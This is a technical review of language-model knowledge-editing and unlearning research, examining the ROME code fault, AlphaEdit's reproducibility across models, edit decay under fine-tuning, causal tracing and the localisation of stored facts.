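### How one edit could wreck a model

In early 2024, several teams reported that a single ROME edit could ruin a model. The edited model repeated one word endlessly, failed at ordinary tasks, lost earlier edits and could not be edited further. Only edits to certain facts had this effect, so the cause seemed to lie in the method or the facts. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found no explanation in ROME's mathematics. They then compared the published formula with the released code and found that the two did not match. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently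 found the same discrepancy.

To help an edit work in different contexts, ROME places various random texts in front of the prompt and averages the resulting keys. Call this average k̄, and call the key from the bare prompt kᵘ. The formula needs k̄ throughout, but the code mixed the two:

coded update = (v* − Wkᵘ)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀkᵘ)

This hardly matters if the two keys are similar. Now suppose that C is the identity matrix, k̄ is (1, 0) and kᵘ is (0.01, 1). The correct denominator is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, whereas the coded one is 1 × 0.01 + 0 × 1 = 0.01, which makes the update 100 times too large. If r is the change the value needs, and is about the same for both keys, the two versions have these effects:

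| Key | Change with the correct formula | Change with the released code |
|---|---|---|
| k̄ = (1, 0) | r | 100r |
| kᵘ = (0.01, 1) | 0.01r | r |

The released code produces exactly the right value for the bare prompt, which efficacy scores use, but keys that resemble k̄ receive a hundred times the intended change. An edit could therefore pass its efficacy test and still ruin the model.

Yang and colleagues found that the denominator averaged 0.04 for the harmful edits and 9.60 for ordinary ones in GPT-2 XL, and 0.04 and 12.78 in GPT-J. They then used k̄ throughout and compared perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 69 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 69 equally likely tokens. The table shows the highest perplexity after any single harmful edit.

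| Model | Before editing | Released code | Corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8 | 26,084.7 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 49.0 | 25,909.2 | 51.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 33.2 | 10,574.8 | 33.2 |

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful edits had a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token in these models cannot attend to any other token, and its key is unlike those of later tokens. Adding random text before the subject moves it to a later position, so k̄ and kᵘ are far apart.

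Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral did not collapse after the same edits because their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, put a special marker at the start of every input, so the subject is never the first token. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models collapsed too. Someone comparing the models without knowing this could have concluded that Llama stores facts more robustly than GPT-J.

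Of the 21,919 edits in CounterFact, 21 harmed Llama-2-7B, and the subjects of those 21 end in a full stop. The same edits did no harm to four other models, and the reason is still unknown.

With the fault corrected, ROME no longer wrecks the model on the formerly harmful edits, but it cannot make those edits reliably, a weakness the fault had hidden. Its efficacy on them was only 5% in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama-2-7B, compared with more than 90% on ordinary edits. The small example shows why, since the correct update gives the bare prompt's key only 1% of the change it needs. Putting random text in front of the test prompt raised efficacy to between 91% and 100%, but paraphrase generalisation stayed between 17% and 33%.

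Gupta and colleagues tested the correction on 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J. Efficacy was 62.4% with the released code and 97.9% with the corrected code. They also report better paraphrase generalisation and specificity when each edit starts from a fresh model. This holds for GPT-J, where paraphrase generalisation rose from 96.3% to 99.1% and specificity from 75.8% to 80.6%. In GPT-2 XL, however, paraphrase generalisation fell slightly, from 96.4% to 95.8%, and specificity barely changed.

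In July 2026, Benz and colleagues tested the explanation with three new edits in GPT-2 XL. An edit that changed China's location to Antarctica, with "China" as the first token, increased perplexity fiftyfold. An edit with a longer subject and another with its subject in mid-sentence did not damage the model. The corrected code, which is now part of the EasyEdit toolkit, removed the problem.

The fault probably distorted later comparisons too. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) ran the baseline methods with their original code and reports an efficacy of 57.5% for ROME after 2,000 sequential edits in GPT-J. The corrected ROME did far better on the same model and dataset after more than twice as many edits, so much of AlphaEdit's lead over ROME on GPT-J may come from the fault. But the fault cannot explain all of AlphaEdit's lead, because ROME scored only 64.4% on Llama-3-8B, which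 has the protective marker.

### From MEMIT to AlphaEdit

MEMIT extends ROME's approach to many facts at once. Let the columns of K₁ be the keys of the new facts and V₁ their target values, and let K₀ hold a sample of keys whose values should stay the same. MEMIT looks for the change Δ that minimises two errors together:

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²

The first term is the error on the new facts, and the second is the disturbance to the old ones. With R = V₁ − WK₁, the solution is

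Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT therefore accepts some damage to old facts if this helps the new ones. Fang and colleagues argue that the damage builds up over many rounds until the model fails. AlphaEdit is meant to rule it out by allowing changes only in directions that the old keys do not use:

1. Collect K₀ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia and compute K₀K₀ᵀ.
2. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix. They are perpendicular directions, and each has an eigenvalue that measures how heavily the old keys use it.
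3. Keep only the directions whose eigenvalue is zero, which make up the null space. If Û is the matrix with these directions as columns, then P = ÛÛᵀ removes everything from a key except its part in the null space. For the old keys nothing remains, so PK₀ = 0.
4. Replace Δ with ΔP. The old values then stay the same whatever Δ is, because (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀.
5. Choose Δ to fit the new facts while keeping the update small and disturbing earlier edits, whose keys are in Kₚ, as little as possible.

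The result is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Suppose keys have two dimensions and the only old key is (10, 0). The first direction has an eigenvalue of 100 and the second has an eigenvalue of 0, so P turns any key (a, b) into (0, b). Suppose a new fact has the key (1, 3) and needs a change of r.

The smallest unrestricted update multiplies r by the row (0.1, 0.3). The new key then receives 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1 times r, as intended. But the old key also receives 0.1 × 10 = 1 times r, so the old fact changes as much as the new one. Projection turns the row into (0, 0.3), so the old key receives nothing and the new key receives 0.9r. AlphaEdit's full formula gives the same row, since 3/(3² + 1) = 0.3. The new key receives 0.1r less than intended because the formula also keeps the update small.

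### What the guarantee assumes

AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the keys in the sample. Even with the full sample, 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B lowered specificity on CounterFact from 89.5% to 67.9%, so many neighbouring facts had either lost their protection or never had it. When Fang and colleagues reduced the sample to a tenth of its size, specificity after editing fell further, to 56.1%.

The null space is also an approximation. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in a real model, so AlphaEdit treats any eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero. This threshold is fixed, but the size of the activations differs between models. The same threshold could therefore leave hardly any room for edits in one model and do little to protect existing knowledge in another.

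An edit also needs a key that extends into the null space. In the example, a new fact with the key (1, 0.1) would receive only about 1% of the change it needs. Later edits share this space with earlier ones. If the edit for (1, 3) is already in place and the next fact has the key (0, 2), the formula gives a coefficient of 2/(9 + 4 + 1) = 1/7. The second fact then receives 2/7, or 29%, of the change it needs, compared with 80% if it had come first. The edit also shifts the first fact's value by 43% of the change the second fact needs. Real models have far more dimensions, but still a finite number.

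Finally, the guarantee concerns only old knowledge. It does not promise that the new fact will take hold.

### AlphaEdit on eight models

Suresh and Hariharan ran AlphaEdit on its three original models and five others. The table shows efficacy in per cent before and after 2,000 edits. ZsRE is the stricter test because the model has to predict the answer's tokens, not just give the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

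| Model | CounterFact, before | CounterFact, after | ZsRE, before | ZsRE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (original) | 7.8 | 99.3 | 37.0 | 94.5 |
| GPT-2 XL (original) | 22.1 | 99.5 | 23.7 | 93.1 |
| GPT-J (original) | 15.7 | 99.8 | 27.8 | 99.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3 | 91.7 | 29.9 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 32.7 | 92.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.7 | 99.8 | 40.9 | 96.8 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 46.4 | 48.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
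| Gemma 2 (2B) | 12.8 | 45.3 | 10.9 | 0.4 |

On the original models, AlphaEdit's reproduced CounterFact scores are within half a point of the published ones. The method also transfers to Qwen2.5 and the smaller Llamas, but not to Phi-3 or Gemma 2. An early sign of this was in the original paper's appendix, where AlphaEdit reached only 70.8% efficacy on Phi-1.5. Fang and colleagues nevertheless presented that result as evidence of robustness across architectures, because AlphaEdit outperformed two rival methods.

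### Is the architecture to blame?

Phi-3 stores three attention matrices as a single block, and does the same with two matrices in the MLP. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this is why the editing formula fails on Phi-3. They suggest that fusing the matrices changes the geometry of the keys, so the projection protects the wrong directions.

Fusion is unlikely to be the cause, because it only changes how the matrices are stored. Multiplying a hidden state by two stacked matrices gives the same numbers as multiplying it by each one separately. Fusion could still break a program that looks for a matrix by name, but the paper's own checks showed that the program had found the right matrix. A direct test would be to split the fused blocks, which leaves the model's output unchanged, and run AlphaEdit again.

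The scores from before any editing suggest that the problem lies in the measurement instead. Phi-3 preferred the false answer in 46.4% of cases, compared with 8% to 22% for the other seven models, and its ZsRE score was 2.2%. Given "The capital of France is", it assigned Paris a probability of 0.00014 and Berlin 0.00017. Yet the model wrote fluent and factually coherent text when it generated freely. A model that can do this should score much better, so the test was probably using the wrong probabilities.

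The diagnostics contain a possible reason. Phi-3's tokenizer split "Paris" into two tokens, 29871 and 3681. In Llama 2's vocabulary, which Phi-3 largely shares, token 29871 is a bare space. The test may therefore have measured how likely the model was to produce a stray space before the answer, which would be about equally unlikely for Paris and Berlin. Suresh and Hariharan also note that Phi-3, which is tuned for chat, may respond poorly to unfinished sentences.

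They did find and repair a similar fault for Gemma 2. Its tokenizer adds a start marker to every piece of text, including the target answers, so the program was scoring the marker instead of the answer. After the repair, Gemma 2 gave Paris a probability of 0.20 and Berlin 0.0001. AlphaEdit still failed, which suggests a second problem. Repairing the test for Phi-3 might also reveal another problem.

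For Gemma 2, the proposed cause is an extra normalisation layer, which rescales the MLP's output before it is added to the hidden state. The layer divides the output by its root mean square, a measure of its overall size, and then applies learned scaling factors. If the output is (3, 4), dividing by 3.54 gives (0.85, 1.13). If an edit doubles the output to (6, 8), the divisor also doubles, which again gives (0.85, 1.13). An edit can therefore change W without changing the hidden state.

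This could well explain why the model does not learn new facts. Suresh and Hariharan also suggest that normalisation undermines the protection of old facts, but this doesn't follow, because if the projection leaves the MLP's output for an old key unchanged, the normalised output is unchanged too. Gemma 2 was still damaged, as its specificity on CounterFact fell from 86.1% to 55.2%. Normalisation cannot explain this drop by itself, but it might in combination with an approximate null space that let part of a large update through.

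Suresh and Hariharan may also have edited the wrong layers. AlphaEdit gives settings only for the models it tested, so they followed common practice and chose layers 15% to 30% of the way through each new model. MEMIT would be a useful control because it shares most of AlphaEdit's procedure but has no null-space projection. If MEMIT failed on Gemma 2 in the same way, the projection would not be the main problem.

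### More than 2,000 edits

AlphaEdit seemed to break down between 2,000 and 5,000 edits. The table shows its efficacy on CounterFact as the edits accumulate.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space fills up at around 5,000 edits. They add that GPT-J's recovery may be real or an artefact of the evaluation.

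An artefact is much more likely. Judging by its standard error, GPT-J's last score covers all 10,000 edits. If the first 5,000 had stayed at 48% and every later edit had worked, the overall score would be 74%. For the score to reach 97.8%, the later edits, which wrote unrelated facts, would also have had to restore nearly all the earlier facts that had been lost.

The efficacy scores at 5,000 edits are suspicious in themselves. Four models of very different sizes all score within a point of each other, just below the 50% expected from guessing. Llama-3-8B was clearly not guessing on other tasks at that stage. Its score for judging the sentiment of film reviews had fallen from 0.98 before editing to 0.86, and its MMLU score from 0.61 to 0.52. By 10,000 edits, these two scores had dropped to 0.38 and 0.11, yet its efficacy had risen.

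Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also made 10,000 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit in *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. Efficacy was 98.9% in GPT-J, close to Suresh and Hariharan's result, but 92.9% in GPT-2 XL, compared with their 48.5%. Differences in batch size or code could explain the gap. Until the cause is known, the claim that AlphaEdit fails at 5,000 edits has little support.

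The loss of general ability is better documented, and it can begin much earlier. Llama-3.2-3B's MMLU score fell from 0.54 to 0.16 after 1,000 edits and to 0.09 after 2,000, even though its efficacy was 97.5% at that point. This contradicts Suresh and Hariharan's own conclusion that no model showed an abrupt drop. The larger Llama-3-8B still scored 0.60 after 3,000 edits. AlphaEdit's claim to preserve general ability therefore holds for the original paper's model but not for a smaller one from the same developer.

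Editing also damaged safety training. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests while answering harmless ones that sound dangerous, Llama-3-8B scored 0.84 both before editing and after 5,000 edits. Its score fell to 0.33 after 6,000 edits and stayed there. A model that gives the same response to every request would score about 0.33 if the two kinds of request were equally common.

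### The unexplained gap in text quality

The reproduction did not match the original paper on two measures of generated text. Fluency measures the variety of word sequences and falls when a model repeats itself. Consistency compares the model's text about a subject with a Wikipedia text about the new answer, so a successful edit should raise it. The gap is larger for consistency:

| Model | Published, before | Published, after | Reproduced, before | Reproduced, after |
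|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.1 | 32.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 31.9 | 39.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| GPT-J | 29.7 | 42.1 | 14.9 | 15.4 |

Most of the gap existed before any editing, so AlphaEdit cannot be the whole cause. Suresh and Hariharan traced part of it to a custom function that generates text for several prompts at once. The function sets up its memory of the prompts based on the shortest one, which may misalign the longer ones. When they switched to a standard function and ran one prompt at a time, the unedited models' consistency moved closer to the published values.

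The edited models' consistency stayed low, and their text was still incoherent. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether AlphaEdit damages writing in a way that efficacy and specificity don't measure or the released code has another fault, and they list this as an open problem. It matters in practice because a model with 99% efficacy is of little use if it can't write a coherent paragraph about the edited fact.

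### Whether edits survive further training

Developers often fine-tune a model for a new task after editing it. Cheng and colleagues tested how this affects MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits by fine-tuning edited models on 170,000 common-sense questions. They tested 232 configurations, according to their abstract, and concluded that AlphaEdit's edits decay more than MEMIT's.

The conclusion is only partly right. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact before and after fine-tuning with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

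| Model and number of edits | MEMIT, before | MEMIT, after | AlphaEdit, before | AlphaEdit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 100 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, 10,000 | 87.0 | 70.2 | 87.4 | 37.9 |
| GPT-J, 100 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 | 99.1 | 94.3 | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, 100 | 97.0 | 83.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, 10,000 | 79.2 | 62.1 | 92.9 | 53.9 |

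AlphaEdit's edits were clearly more fragile than MEMIT's in Llama-2-7B. In GPT-J they held up at least as well as MEMIT's at 10,000 edits, and in GPT-2 XL the more fragile method depended on the number of edits. Testing only Llama-2-7B would therefore have supported a general claim that AlphaEdit's edits are more fragile, which the GPT-J results contradict.

Some of the comparisons on ZsRE are misleading because most of MEMIT's edits had never worked, so fine-tuning had little to undo. After 10,000 edits in Llama-2-7B, MEMIT's efficacy was 48.6%, barely above the unedited model's 45.6%, and it was still 48.6% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduced AlphaEdit's efficacy from 84.3% to 46.0%, erasing nearly all of its gain over the unedited model.

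The most dramatic result came from fine-tuning all the weights of GPT-2 XL. In models with 100 CounterFact edits, fine-tuning reduced AlphaEdit's efficacy from 100% to 19%, while MEMIT's stayed at 97%. In the corresponding ZsRE experiment, AlphaEdit's efficacy, paraphrase and specificity scores matched those of a fine-tuned model that had never been edited to two decimal places. Fine-tuning may have completely erased the edits, or the program may have evaluated the wrong model.

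Cheng and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only some of the layers. In a model they label Llama 2, AlphaEdit's efficacy after 1,000 edits was 91% when they trained all the layers, 58% when they trained only the edited ones, and 60% when they trained only the others. Several of the scores match those they list elsewhere for GPT-2 XL, so the label may be wrong. Their abstract recommends training the edited layers to remove malicious edits. But in GPT-J, with 100 MEMIT edits on ZsRE, training only the edited layers preserved more edits than training all of them, with an efficacy of 96% compared with 90%.

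They left a fifth model out of the fine-tuning tests because editing it had worked so poorly. This was Llama 3.1 8B, further trained by DeepSeek on the output of its reasoning model R1. With 100 MEMIT edits, efficacy on ZsRE rose only from 25% to between 28% and 31%, depending on which layers they edited. After 10,000 edits it was below 4%. On CounterFact, which has a more lenient success criterion, efficacy was still 86% to 97% after 100 edits.

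Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences between the GPT and Llama architectures may explain the failure. But this DeepSeek model has the same architecture as Llama 3.1 8B, and Benz and colleagues showed a single ROME edit working on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. If MEMIT also works on that version under the same test, the difference must come from the weights that DeepSeek's extra training produced.

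## Where knowledge is stored and how it is entangled

Locate-then-edit methods assume that researchers can find where a model stores a fact, and that an edit works because it changes the weights there. The evidence for the second assumption is weak, which makes it harder to diagnose why a method fails on a new model. If both assumptions were true, researchers might only need to locate the fact again, since training can leave the same fact in different layers of different models.

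### Causal tracing

ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, a choice that Meng and colleagues based on causal tracing. The technique corrupts the prompt and then looks for the hidden states that restore the answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model normally and record its internal states. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
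2. Add random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer put back the state recorded in step 1. In practice, researchers restore a window of adjacent layers, usually five or ten.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.
5. Do the same for every token and layer.

The result for each position is

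tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p original − p noisy)

If restoring one position raises the probability to 0.60, the effect is 0.599 / 0.922, or about 0.65. A large effect means the state at this position carries much of the information about the answer, but it doesn't show that the weights in this layer are the best ones to change.

### Tracing and edit success

Hase and colleagues tested, fact by fact, whether editing works better at the layers where tracing locates a fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly and used ROME to edit each one at nine of the model's 28 layers. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT make their changes, but editing still worked on them. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers, edit success was barely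 related to the tracing results.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. But ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so edit success is less sensitive to the choice of layer than these figures suggest. Most of the variance probably comes from the last layer, leaving little for tracing to explain.

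The other experiments were a fairer test of tracing. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Layer choice explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most closely linked to edit success when the edit had to make the model answer a noisy prompt correctly, which is almost exactly what tracing measures. Results were similar on GPT-2 XL and on ZsRE, but the largest model tested was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters.

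Edits may succeed at layers where tracing doesn't locate a fact because information about a subject builds up over many layers, and a strong change at one layer can override what the others contribute. Many layers could store a fact, though only some do. Tracing shows where the information is during normal use, but not where a change could override it.

If an edit only overrides the old fact, the old fact may come back. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) used ROME to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as US president. The model returned to Biden when the prompt began with the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" AlphaEdit had 100% efficacy, but the old answer came back in 73% of test cases when a Wikipedia summary of it preceded the prompt. The test cases were already prone to this problem, so the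 rate for ordinary edits is probably lower.

In the edited models, MLP layers lowered the probability of the old answer, while some attention modules in later layers raised it. Xie and colleagues conclude that certain attention heads in those later layers still encode the original fact. But the added text always contained the old answer, so these heads may have been partly copying it from the prompt.

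### Whether one layer suits every fact and model

If tracing cannot identify the best layer to edit, researchers have to find it by trial and error. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts share the same best layer. If so, one search per model would be enough. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) found much more variation when a ROME edit made in English had to work in other languages. Its mismatch score measures roughly how much of the change needed in the second language the English edit fails to supply. For Hindi, the best layer in Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 4 to 24, and no layer was best for more than 27 of the 82 facts. Choosing the best layer for each fact lowered the mismatch only from 0.895 to 0.801, so poor layer choice was not the main obstacle. The two findings are compatible because the best layer for an English edit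 may not be the best for its translation.

Model families also differ in how they recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. In the Qwen-based models, attention in the earliest layers contributed more to recall than the MLPs did, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-style models. AlphaEdit, which changes only MLP weights, still worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, so a difference in how models recall facts is not enough to predict that an editing method will fail to transfer.

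### A different way to locate facts

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, but argue that another way of locating facts is useful. They divide recall into two stages. In the first, fact lookup, early MLP layers add information about the subject to its hidden state, for example that an athlete plays basketball. In the second, later components extract this information and turn it into an answer. Methods that judge a component by its effect on the output, such as causal tracing, tend to select second-stage components. Editing those may leave the knowledge in the model, where another question format can reach it.

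The researchers looked for the lookup layers for athletes by training simple classifiers, called probes, to predict each athlete's sport from the hidden states at each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers. The table shows how often models still gave the right answer after unlearning the basketball players.

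| Weights trained | Completing a sentence (%) | Multiple choice (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Chosen by attribution patching, a faster approximation | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| All weights | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

The models trained on components chosen by attribution patching never completed the sentence with the right sport, but they usually picked it from a list. Models given fact-lookup training picked it far less often, 11% of the time, compared with 19.6% for models trained on all the weights. Guessing among the four sports would give about 25%, so the 11% score is no better evidence of forgetting than the 19.6% score.

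Fact lookup had a clearer advantage when the task was to give individual athletes a new sport. Only these edits carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, where they led the other localisations by more than 40 points. Guo and colleagues then retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the old knowledge after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after fact-lookup edits. However, edits that trained all the weights, or a random selection of them, were competitive on this test. The results show that targeting the wrong components makes unlearning fragile, but it is less clear whether targeting the right ones is better than not targeting any.

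The 2023 and 2024 findings hardly conflict. Hase and colleagues mainly tested whether the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt, and on that kind of test Guo and colleagues also found little difference between most ways of choosing which weights to edit. Differences appeared when Guo and colleagues changed the question format or retrained the model. The two teams also located facts differently, and neither tested whether the lookup layers found for a particular fact predict how robust an edit to that fact will be.

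Causal tracing can also select different kinds of components in different models. It tended to select later MLP layers in Gemma-7B, but in Gemma-2-9B it selected some of the early lookup layers. Two research teams may therefore both report "editing guided by causal tracing" after changing different stages of recall. Guo and colleagues average their main results over three models, so those results don't show whether the disadvantage of tracing was smaller in Gemma-2-9B.

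### A model whose storage place is known

Tests of localisation usually have no known correct answer to compare with. If one method places a fact in layer 5 and another places it in layer 12, a third method can't show which is right. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *LACUNA* by deciding where the facts go before the model learns them.

The researchers divided 1,200 invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights that they allowed to store these details. When the model trained on text about someone in a group, only that group's weights could change. Training on ordinary text updated all the weights, so that the model kept its general abilities. With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models did not memorise the details reliably. The researchers built two OLMo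 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, then tried to remove three groups and keep the other three.

The team measured precision with an AUC over pairs of weights, one from where the facts are stored and one from elsewhere, so a method that ignores where the facts are stored scores 0.5. They scored the changes in several ways and used each method's best result. They compared AlphaEdit, MemFlex (which uses gradients to choose parts of the model to change) and SimNPO (a variant of NPO) with OracleGrad, for which they specified the weights to change. The table shows results for email addresses, including the share of each address that the model still predicted correctly.

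| Method | AUC, 1B | AUC, 7B | Address still predicted, 1B (%) | Address still predicted, 7B (%) | MMLU change, 7B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 63.2 | 37.1 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 0.500 | 36.8 | 1.6 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 0.512 | 17.7 | 9.8 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 0.911 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −1.5 |

None of the three existing methods located the right weights, even when they suppressed the addresses well. SimNPO caused more forgetting than MemFlex in the smaller model and less in the larger one, where it also severely damaged general ability. The finding about OracleGrad is that it caused thorough forgetting of the addresses with little damage. Its high AUC is not itself a finding, because the method could change only the correct weights.

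Boglioni and colleagues also trained the unlearned models on other people's details and asked them for the removed details up to 200 times per person. Models unlearned with OracleGrad revealed the fewest email addresses, while those unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex generally revealed many. But for phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted this test as well as OracleGrad did, with an AUC of only about 0.51. Precise targeting may therefore help make forgetting last, but other methods can too.

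OracleGrad also uses a different training objective from the other methods, so some of its advantage may come from the objective rather than the location. Running the same objective on a random set of weights of equal size would separate the two effects.

A method such as AlphaEdit also could not find this storage pattern. The pattern scatters each group's facts over individual weights, while AlphaEdit changes a whole matrix at a time, so a score near 0.5 is almost inevitable. The team also tried storing the facts in whole attention heads and MLP neurons, which worked about as well for memorisation, but used the scattered version for the main experiments. Repeating the comparison on the whole-neuron version would test the existing editors more fairly. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in such a confined way.

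### What an edit leaves undetermined

Even finding the right weights would not determine how an edited model answers other questions. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* argues this in terms of identifiability, meaning whether the training data determine a single model. When an edit trains the model on one sentence, x*, the training loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to that sentence's tokens. If a question z never appears in the training data, so that p(z) = 0, the model's answer to z can change in any way without affecting the loss. Any number of models can therefore fit the edit perfectly and disagree about z.

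One edit in the paper's dataset moves the origin of Spike Hughes, a musician, from London to Philadelphia. Three edited models could respond like this:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike Hughes originates from | Philadelphia | Philadelphia | Philadelphia |
| The profession of Spike Hughes is | musician | musician | Philadelphia |
| A famous food from the city Spike Hughes comes from | cheesesteaks | fish and chips | Philadelphia |

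All three fit the edit equally well. Which one a researcher gets depends on the model's state before the edit, the weights the method may change, and the optimiser (the procedure that searches for the new values).

The learning rate, which controls how far the optimiser moves at each step, mattered a great deal. MEMIT uses a high rate of 0.5 to find the hidden state that produces the new answer, and many later methods, including AlphaEdit, kept this setting. In Llama-3.1-8B, it produced hidden states much larger than normal, even after a step that limits their size. The researchers lowered the rate to 0.01 and allowed 100 steps instead of 25. The new states were within the normal range, and the edited model gave the new answer in the wrong places less often than a model edited with MEMIT-LTI, which adds three loss terms to prevent this.

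The typical size of hidden states varies between models, so a fixed learning rate could distort some models more than others. This is a plausible reason that findings fail to transfer, but the researchers ran the comparison only on Llama.

Identifiability is a limited explanation for failed transfer. In every model, success on the edited prompt guarantees nothing about other prompts, so identifiability does not predict which models will fail. It also does not explain AlphaEdit's poor efficacy on Gemma 2, because that failure was on the edited prompt itself.

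Strictly, the argument applies to reworded questions as well as multi-step ones. Yet MEMIT's success rate on paraphrases was between 96% and 99% on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. What the models had learned before the edit evidently determined those answers quite tightly, even though the training sentence did not.

### A failure that does transfer

The same paper reports a failure, called subject overfitting, that looks much the same in several model families. An overfitted model, like Model C, gives the new answer to almost any question about the edited subject. The researchers tested for this with 458 prompts about a different property of the subject and counted how often the new answer was more probable than the correct one.

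| Model | Unedited (%) | MEMIT (%) | ROME (%) | MEND (%) | Fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 | 72.9 | 57.4 | 26.0 | 88.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.4 | 70.3 | 50.9 | 24.0 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.3 | 75.3 | 67.3 | 51.3 | 91.7 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 12.9 | 89.1 | 96.3 | 97.6 | 80.6 |

MEMIT's rates on the three larger models are close enough that the differences could be chance. When the prompt kept the property but named another subject, the new answer won in only 18% to 21% of cases on these models, not far above the 10% to 16% before editing. The edits had therefore become attached to the subject.

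This happens because MEMIT identifies a fact by the hidden state at the subject's last token, so the change can take effect whenever the subject appears, whatever the question. The edit is meant to change only where Spike Hughes comes from, but a model that says "Philadelphia" whenever Spike Hughes comes up satisfies it equally well.

MEND's rate, by contrast, ranged from 24% to 98%. Its side effects may vary so much more because MEND needs a newly trained editing network for each model. A failure caused by a fixed feature of the method is more likely to transfer than one that depends on what the method learns from each model. But even MEMIT's rate was higher on the smallest model, so the model still has some influence.

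### Entanglement

Two pieces of knowledge are entangled if a model represents them with shared structure. The biology of viruses and the treatment of viral disease are probably entangled in most models, so removing one is likely to damage the other. Earlier studies varied the data or the unlearning method but kept the model fixed, which left it unclear whether the model's internal organisation was responsible for the damage. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) kept the data and methods fixed and varied only the model.

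The researchers trained six models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, were the forget set. To separate biology from the rest, they used selective gradient masking, which reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in every layer for biology. While the masking was on, biology articles could change only these parts, and the model was trained on a tenth of the other articles with these parts switched off. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual. The six models used masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training.

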